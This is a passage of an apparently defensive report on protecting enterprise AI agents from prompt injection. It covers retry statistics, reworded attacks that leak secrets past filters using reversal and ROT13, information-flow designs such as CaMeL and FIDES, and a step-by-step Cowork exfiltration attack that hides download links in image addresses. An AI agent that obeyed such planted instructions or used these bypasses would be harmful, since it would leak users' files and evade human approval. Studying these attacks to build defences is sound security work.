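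Ye and colleagues would expect such scores to overstate a model's resistance to new attacks. OpenAI partly agrees, at least about older tests. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the common ones, so OpenAI trained a separate model to invent new attacks. The scores cannot show whether a model recognises the source of a text or only the style of past attacks. Developers could check by running the probes on their newest models, but outside researchers lack the access to do so.

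### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If the attempts are independent, the formula for accidents over many steps also gives the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds: 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, where *p* is now the success rate of a single attempt. We can compare this prediction with the results developers have published. The results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen without additional safeguards come from VentureBeat. The last two rows come from Anthropic's newer benchmark.

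| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Retrying helps the attacker a great deal, but less than the formula predicts. Some scenarios seem to resist nearly every attempt, while others give way quickly, and the average success rate for a single attempt doesn't show this difference. For example, an average of 1% across a hundred companies could mean that every company faces a 1% risk from each email, in which case a patient attacker would eventually get into all of them. It could also mean that one company is defenceless and the other ninety-nine are immune, in which case the defenceless company loses its data to the first email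 and retrying gains nothing.

Real attackers can also make more than fifteen attempts. A supplier could send one email to each of 1,000 employees. If each email has an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one agent follows the instructions is 86%. The risk is lower if all the emails contain the same text, because a model that ignores it once will probably ignore it again, but attackers can vary the text, and automated tools such as Cato's make this easy. The risk is also lower if some agents don't retrieve the email, can't reach anything valuable or have no way to send data out.

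Additional safeguards reduce these rates but do not eliminate the problem. They lowered the rate for Opus 4.6 over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without them, so the agent's task made more difference than the safeguards did.

A 2% miss rate would be excellent for a spam filter, because each missed message wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time. But an injection that gets through can leak everything the employee is allowed to open, and a failed attempt may leave the attacker with nothing worse than an unanswered email.

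## Controls that limit the damage

A company can try to recognise hidden instructions, or it can limit what a deceived agent can do. Filters, model training and warnings around untrusted text are recognition controls, and they fail when an attack looks like ordinary text. A containment control, such as a rule that lets an agent share files only with colleagues, works the same way whether or not an attacker has taken over the model. Containment also blocks some legitimate requests from employees, a problem that recognition controls mostly avoid.

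### Warnings, removal and checks

Software can mark a supplier's text as untrusted, with delimiters and a warning, or it can remove forbidden text before the model receives it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, explain the difference with a formula for the risk *R* that the model does something forbidden:

*R* = *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀

Here *q* is the chance that the forbidden text still reaches the model, *p*₁ is the chance of a violation when it does, and *p*₀ is the chance when it doesn't. A warning leaves *q* at 100%, so the risk depends entirely on the model's behaviour. If, for illustration, the model acts on the text 20% of the time, the risk is 20%. Software that removes the text in 95% of cases would cut the risk to 1%, assuming that *p*₀ is zero. If a separate check then stopped nine out of ten forbidden actions, the risk would fall to 0.1%.

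Removal works for another department's files, which the agent doesn't need, but not for the supplier contracts, which it has to read. For those contracts, the company depends on the model's behaviour and on any checks between the model and its tools. Alpay and Alpay tested two very small models, so their results don't show how much a warning helps leading models.

### The Framing Gap tests

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) reports tests of several recognition controls. Rahman and Kim gave an agent an invented secret, told it to send the secret only to one trusted address, and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's tools only recorded each call, so nothing left the computer. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret when it read a clean version of the page and leaked it when it read the attacker's version.

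OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted all ten conventional attacks, such as direct commands and hidden text. Rahman and Kim then reworded the request so that the secret looked like a routine technical detail, for example a "signature" that a web address had to include. Across eight such wordings, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 32% of trials in one run and 40% in another, and the two best wordings worked every time. Success rates for five paraphrases of the signature attack ranged from 0% to 100%, but an attacker who tried three of them would succeed about 96% of the time. Thirteen pages built around new ideas all failed, so an attacker gains more from using a page that already works than from trying a new idea.

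The controls had very different effects on the reworded attacks:

| Control | Model | Secret leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against disclosing the secret | GPT-4o | 31.9% |
| Rule listing forbidden uses "in any form" | GPT-4o | 0% |
| Same list without "in any form" | GPT-4o | 48.8% |
| No separation of page and instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% |
| Page in its own input channel | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% |
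| SecAlign, a training method | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% |
| Model that plans kept apart from model that reads | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% |

The basic rule achieved little, since GPT-4o leaked the secret in 38.1% of trials with no rule. In all 20 trials, SecAlign stopped the kind of plain command that its developers had trained it to resist, but the training didn't carry over to the reworded attacks. The results for SecAlign and the separate channel come from single runs, so they don't establish that either made matters worse.

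One recognition control, a separate model that only judged whether a page contained an attack, flagged every reworded page and no clean ones. However, Rahman and Kim had described the behaviour to the model in advance, and they call the result an upper bound. Attackers who can adapt their text have defeated most published defences of this kind.

Rahman and Kim also tried checking what the agent sent out. A filter that looked for the secret's exact text missed it when the agent wrote it backwards. An improved filter could undo reversal and several other encodings, but it missed ROT13, a simple code that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. An allow-list of destinations blocked every address except the trusted one, regardless of content, so encoding the secret could not get around it. The list also blocked any other address that an employee might legitimately want to use.

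GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the agent made only one decision per trial. The finished ChatGPT product resisted the attack in all 48 valid trials, for reasons outsiders can't determine. The percentages therefore don't estimate the risk in a current product, but they show how much a recognition control can depend on the attacker's wording.

### Rewriting the text or replaying the decision

Some newer defences change the text before the agent acts on it. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tests defences against instructions disguised as ordinary professional writing. Paraphrasing each document before the agent read it stopped more of these attacks than Llama Guard 4, a filter model. But a defence that halved the attack success rate on one model could have no effect on another, and between 3% and 13% of attacks in financial documents still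 worked. Paraphrasing also adds another rewriting step, which can change contract terms such as "thirty days".

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether an action depends on the user's request or on suspicious text. Before the agent acts, software repeats the decision with the suspicious text cleaned up. In the supplier task, the agent would still propose sharing the memo with the finance team, as the employee asked, but it would no longer propose sharing a folder with a stranger, because that came only from the hidden instruction.

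In Zhang and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed an average of 76.1% of its tasks while under attack. Between 2.06% and 5.15% of harmless cases set off a false alarm. The method works less well for actions that properly depend on a document, such as searching for an amendment that a contract mentions. The software has to remove commands and keep facts, so it must again recognize which is which.

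### Labelling the supplier contracts

Information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, and where the data may go is restricted by fixed rules rather than by the model's judgment. According to *SPA* (2026), confidentiality labels keep sensitive information from people who may not receive it, and integrity labels keep untrustworthy information from influencing important actions.

**Label each input.** When the agent opens a file, software attaches a list of permitted readers and a mark for whether the company trusts the source to direct the agent:

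| Input | Permitted readers | Trusted to direct the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Purchasing, finance, legal | Yes |
| Thirty-nine supplier contracts | Purchasing, finance, legal | No |
| One restricted contract | Purchasing, legal | No |
| The approved budget | Purchasing, finance | Yes |

The contracts are untrusted even though the company signed them, because suppliers wrote much of the text.

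**Carry the labels forward.** Anything the agent makes from several inputs inherits the restrictions of all of them. If the memo draws on documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, then

readers(memo) = readers(*d*₁) ∩ readers(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(*d*ₙ)

where ∩ means "the people on both lists". The memo is trusted only if every input is. A memo on the thirty-nine ordinary contracts is therefore untrusted, and purchasing, finance and legal may read it.

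Software can **block forbidden flows** by comparing the labels with a rule before each tool call. The rule for sharing might require that every recipient be a permitted reader and that the recipient's address come from a trusted source. The finance team passes both tests because the employee named it in the request, while a stranger's address in a contract fails both. The wording of the hidden instruction doesn't affect the result because the software never interprets it.

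This control can block the sharing that the employee requested. If the memo covers all forty contracts, the restricted one removes the finance team from the list of permitted readers. Adding more documents can shorten the list but never lengthen it. To share the memo with the finance team, the employee must leave out the restricted contract or ask someone with the authority to lift the restriction.

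Microsoft already sells a simplified version of the second step. When Cowork bases new Word, PowerPoint or Outlook content on a labelled file, the content inherits the file's sensitivity label, according to the documentation for Purview, Microsoft's compliance software. If the sources have different labels, Microsoft applies the one with the highest priority, which can lose a restriction. For example, if a memo is based on one file for legal staff only and another for finance staff only, only people in both groups should be able to read it, but a single inherited label would give everyone in one of the groups access. Users can also replace an inherited label.

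### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines labels with a strict division of work. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, which builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models. For the supplier contracts, it would work like this:

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: list the contracts, extract the notice period and renewal date from each, build a table, share it with the finance team.
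2. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the contracts and returns the requested values. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and stores each value with a record of its origin and of who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the company's policy, which is an ordinary Python function, and stops the call if the labels break it.

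A hidden instruction that reaches the quarantined model can at most make it return a wrong value, because that model can't add a step to the program. If the labels and policies are right, the attacker can't choose the agent's actions or have data sent to someone the policy excludes.

The planning model has to write the plan before it reads any documents, which rules out some tasks. An employee can't ask the agent to "do whatever the supplier's email requests", because the plan would have to come from the email. The amendment is a borderline case. The planning model could include a step that checks whether a renewal clause refers to another document and then searches for that document, but only if it anticipated the possibility. An ordinary agent can change its plan after reading the clause.

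The program must also handle results in a format that the planning model hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, found that the agents completed a reasonable share of their tasks only after developers had documented exactly what each tool returns. The paper treats this documentation as a modest, one-time job, which is probably fair for a fixed set of tools but less so for a company that keeps connecting new ones.

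CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. The increase can be much larger when the agent operates a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports about 35 times as many output tokens, although the whole test cost only $5.40.

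### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model read some of what its tools return. FIDES labels the model's context as a whole, so after the model reads one untrusted email, everything it does next counts as untrusted, and the policy can forbid it to send messages outside the company.

An agent under this rule would lose most of its abilities after opening the first contract. FIDES avoids that by hiding untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only the variable's name, such as "contract 7", and can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If the planning model needs a fact from the contract, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as a date or a whole number. A whole number can't contain an instruction to share a folder, so the policy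 can allow the planning model to receive it.

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the right actions depend on the data. An agent saving forty attachments to a folder takes the same actions whatever the attachments contain, but an agent asked to complete "the tasks due today" has to read the to-do list to learn what to do. The fixed formats help when a date or a category determines the next action, but not when the agent must follow free text from an outsider.

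In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and similar tasks with planted attacks, no attack succeeded against FIDES when it used suitable policies. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES's added components reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

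The result of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo was impressive in 2025 but is weaker evidence now. *APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out of its evaluation because the leading models already resist the benchmark's attacks without any defence. The argument for FIDES therefore rests on its design. Its guarantee assumes that the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the initial labels are all trustworthy, and a company with years of mislabelled files can't trust its initial labels.

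### What later studies found

Information-flow control is easy to get slightly wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap in how CaMeL carries labels forward. In their example, an attacker wants to learn whether a bank balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email only if the balance is high, because the decision to send depends on the secret. But a program could take a detour:

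1. Set two public variables, A and B, to "true".
2. If the balance is high, set A to "false".
3. If A is "true", set B to "false".
4. If B is "true", send the email.

When the balance is high, B never changes and the email goes out. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it in a step that depends on a secret. B is therefore not marked, and the email passes the check even though its arrival reveals that the balance is high.

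Garby and colleagues found another leak in the software around CaMeL, which retries after the policy blocks a program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret (the answer to one yes-or-no question), and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. These leaks are flaws in the guarantee, not reports of real thefts. The planning model doesn't read outsiders' text, so an attacker would struggle to make it write a program that exploits them.

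FIDES has deliberate gaps. It doesn't track secrets that influence the agent's decisions, as the balance does here, and it has an option that lets small values such as "yes" or "no" through. Costa and colleagues left this option off in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor who looks at a single run can't tell an intended release from a leak.

Their own system labels every value at every step, and they proved by computer that no information flow escapes the tracking. In simulated banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed, so a company should ask whether a vendor measured its completion rate with the checks on or off.

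*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with cheaper defences on newly generated attacks. With no defence, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, 2.5% succeeded, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With a filter that removes suspicious instructions, 7.5% succeeded and the agent completed 90%. Many companies would choose the filter on these figures, but the test set seems to have been small, since the percentages are all multiples of 2.5, and the filter's 7.5% could rise once attackers had studied it. A selection of older attacks all failed, with or without a defence, so a vendor's perfect score on those attacks would not show that its defence works.

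Other work tries to recover the lost tasks. An agent that stops at a blocked action wastes the work it has already done. *APPA* gives the agent a plan for getting around the block and lets it continue in a separate branch. In one test, the agent completed 35.0% of tasks without the plans and 56.5% without the branches. No attack succeeded in either case, so the plans and branches affected only how many tasks the agent completed.

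*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analyses networks of agents without running any language model. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the loss of useful work. For the supplier contracts, one agent could hold the sharing function and never open a contract. Dividing the work among more agents also kept labels from spreading, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, from 45 pairwise connections for ten agents to 190 for twenty.

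Labels must also persist after the task ends, or a memo based on a hostile contract would count as trusted in the next session. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, lists GAAP, a system that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

### A false price passes every check

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES would catch the supplier's forged annex, which gives a renewal price of €120 instead of the real €100. Software labels the annex as untrusted and readable by the finance team. The quarantined model correctly extracts "120". The interpreter puts the number in the table, which goes to the finance team at an address the employee supplied. Both systems would permit every one of these data flows, even though the memo contains the wrong price.

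A stricter rule that admitted only trusted data would leave the memo empty, because suppliers wrote all forty contracts. Someone would have to declare certain contracts trustworthy, for instance after comparing them with the countersigned copies in the legal archive. The labels would then show which prices in the memo came from an unchecked attachment. The software could print beside each price whether it came from one, or refuse to start a payment based on an unchecked price.

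### Narrower limits

Most companies buy their agents and can't rebuild them around an interpreter, but they can switch off individual abilities.

A read-only agent can't overwrite a contract or change who may open a folder. It writes the memo in the chat window, and the employee saves and shares it. Those last two steps of the supplier task take a person about a minute, and the agent still does the reading, which would take hours. Data can still leak if the chat window loads images from outside servers. Limiting the agent's access to one task doesn't prevent this, but it reduces what a hijacked agent can reveal.

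Blocking an agent's outbound requests stops data from leaving through them. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a setting that blocks all images and links in the answers of agents that companies manage through its Power Platform. The setting also removes links to sources, so employees can no longer click through to check a claim. A company has to weigh the risk of data theft against the risk of missed errors, unless its software can allow links only to the company's own files.

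Microsoft says administrators can also use allow-lists, blocklists and view-only policies to restrict which websites Cowork visits in the Edge browser. An allow-list still fails if a trusted site forwards requests, as Bing did in SearchLeak. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports that Cowork's sandbox, which should have blocked network access, had a similar flaw until August 2026. The three exits in ReLeak are a reason to block access by default instead of blocking only known dangers.

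A company can also split the work between two agents to comply with Meta's Rule of Two, which bars an unsupervised agent from combining untrusted inputs, private data and the power to act. One agent reads the contracts and can't send or share anything. It fills in a form with fixed fields for the supplier name (chosen from a list), the notice period in days and the renewal date. Another agent reads only the form, writes the memo and shares it. Rahman and Kim used a similar split, which reduced leaks to zero while the agent still completed nine of ten harmless tasks. They acknowledge that their tasks were easy because the plan never depended on the page's content.

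The protection depends on which fields the form includes. A field for "other remarks" would let a supplier's sentence pass from the reading agent to the one that can share files. Without that field, the memo leaves out the unusual conditions that a buyer most needs to know about. One compromise is to put the remarks in a separate file that the employee reads directly and the second agent never opens.

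### Box's guardrails

In July 2026, Box announced controls that limit what AI agents can do with the files it stores, according to SiliconANGLE's *Box adds security controls to govern AI agents working with enterprise content* (2026). For agents that customers build in Box, administrators can restrict access based on a file's sensitivity label, require approval for deletions and disable external sharing. For outside agents that connect to Box, they can allow actions such as creating files only in approved folders. Box applies the controls where it stores the files, so they also cover agents based on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

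In the supplier task, disabling external sharing would stop an agent from sharing the contracts folder with a stranger, even if it tried to follow a hidden instruction to do so. An agent that also had access to email could still send the contents that way. Label-based access would keep the agent out of the budget if someone had labelled the budget correctly. Requiring approval for deletions would stop the agent from deleting files on its own, but not from changing "thirty days" to "ninety" in a contract. A company would also want to require approval for edits to signed contracts, perhaps through Box's option to hold high-impact actions for sign-off.

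Box also screens each input for prompt injection and can log, flag or block suspicious text. This screening depends on recognizing an attack, so customers shouldn't expect it to be as reliable as the ban on external sharing. Box planned to release the controls to Enterprise Advanced customers over the following months. It published no test results with the announcement, which SiliconANGLE covered.

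### Approval in Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's *Application card* describes human approval as Cowork's "primary safety mechanism" and claims that it "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". A security company showed in May 2026 that one kind of action escaped it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) discussed on 26 May, sets out the attack:

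1. The user finds a skill online and adds it to Cowork. A skill is a file of instructions for a type of task. Five of the 81 lines in this one serve the attacker.
2. The user asks Cowork to review the week's work, and Cowork loads the skill.
3. The hidden lines describe a service that makes document previews. Cowork obtains download links for the user's files, which work for anyone who has them, and puts the links into image addresses on the attacker's site.
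4. Cowork sends the result to the user as a Teams message. It asks for no approval, because the recipient is the user.
5. The user opens Teams, which tries to load the images and so delivers the links. The attacker downloads the files.

Microsoft's documentation at the time said that Cowork asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. Messages to oneself were an exception, and users had no setting to change this. The danger came from the software that displayed these messages, as it had in EchoLeak, though the exception probably seemed safe because no other person receives them.

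The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, including with Claude Opus 4.7. With only five trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 55%. The hidden text was in a skill, which Cowork is supposed to follow, so the trials don't show how often the same lines would work in a supplier's contract. PromptArmor suggests that other sources would work too, but it demonstrated only the skill, and it sells monitoring of AI products.

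Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a reply to the report. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, updated in August 2026, requires approval for "actions involving other people, such as sending emails or messages". That wording still wouldn't cover a message to oneself, but it doesn't settle whether the exception remains.

Cowork can also act without a new decision from the user in other ways. According to Microsoft's early documentation, an "Approve All" button covers several pending actions, and some background operations, such as running scripts, don't appear as individual steps. For a scheduled task, Cowork may request the necessary approvals once, during setup. If a purchasing employee approves a weekly memo to the finance team this way in January, the approval also covers later memos based on contracts that hadn't yet arrived.

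### What an approver must see

An approval protects the company only if the person can tell a harmful action from a normal one. For a message or a shared file, the request should show:

- every recipient's full address, with outsiders clearly marked;
- the complete content, with each link and image address written out as text;
- the files that the content came from, and their sensitivity labels;
- whether the employee's request or a document led to the action;
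- what will change, and whether anyone can undo it.

Cowork provides part of this. According to Microsoft, it shows a preview of an email or Teams message, gives a risk level for medium- and high-risk actions, and shows technical details under "Show parameters". In the attack PromptArmor demonstrated, a preview of the message as it would look in Teams might have shown an ordinary weekly recap. The signs of the attack were in the image addresses, which led to an unfamiliar site and contained download links. A preview that loaded those images would have sent the links to that site before the user decided whether to approve the message. PromptArmor found that the malicious content stayed hidden in Cowork even when the user clicked on the completed Teams action.

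Informative confirmation requests don't help if people stop reading them. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, and Costa and colleagues also warn that repeated confirmations cause fatigue. Labels could reduce the number of requests. In the supplier task, 45 of the 46 tool calls only read files or save a draft, and sharing the memo with the finance team breaks no rule. Software could let all of these proceed and interrupt the employee only when a flow breaks a policy, such as when the memo includes the restricted contract. The employee would then see one request that gives a specific reason.

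No preview would expose the forged price, because nothing in the memo would look wrong to an approver who hadn't negotiated the contract.

### Audit records

If data leaks anyway, investigators need to reconstruct what the agent did. Suppose a hidden instruction made the agent share the suppliers folder with a stranger. The record needs four things:

- **The request.** It shows that the employee asked for a memo and not for the folder to go outside the company.
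- **The passages the agent read, with the version of each file.** One of them contains the instruction, and the others show what the agent could have revealed.
- **Every tool call, with its inputs and result.** These identify the folder and the address.
- **The authority behind each call.** This means whose permissions the agent used, and who approved the action, if anyone did.

If a log recorded only that a document was shared, the employee would appear responsible, because the agent acted with the employee's access rights. Investigators also need the passages the agent read to tell whether the agent was hijacked or the employee was dishonest.

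Microsoft's audit log for Cowork records how and when people use Cowork, and can include references to the files it accessed, with their sensitivity labels. Microsoft lists typical events such as starting a conversation, running a scheduled prompt, uploading a file and creating a document. Companies can retrieve the full text of conversations separately. A reference to a file is less useful than the passage itself, because someone may edit or delete the file before an investigation starts.

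In 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that if a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it, the audit log could lack any record that Copilot had read the file. A dishonest employee could have used this fault to read documents without being logged. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025. Audit entries are more reliable if the software that fetches a file also logs the access at that moment, because nothing in the prompt or the answer can then prevent the entry.

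### Official guidance

Government and industry bodies now broadly agree that companies should expect some attacks to succeed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command. Programmers can separate commands from data in a database, but not in a language model. The centre compares the model to a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority, and advises companies to design the surrounding system to limit the damage.

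OWASP, a software security non-profit, takes the same position in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for language model applications. Rahman and Kim quote its advice to build the system so that "nothing important breaks" when an attacker fools the model. Prompt injection remains first on the list, and disclosure of sensitive information has moved up to second.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has put more emphasis on testing, which complements the British advice. In January 2025, its AI Safety Institute reported that new attacks raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81%, and recommended that testers adapt their attacks to the system and try each one several times. This approach also applies to containment. A tester who finds that the agent obeys a planted instruction should also check whether the sharing ban, the allow-list and the approval request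 stop the data.
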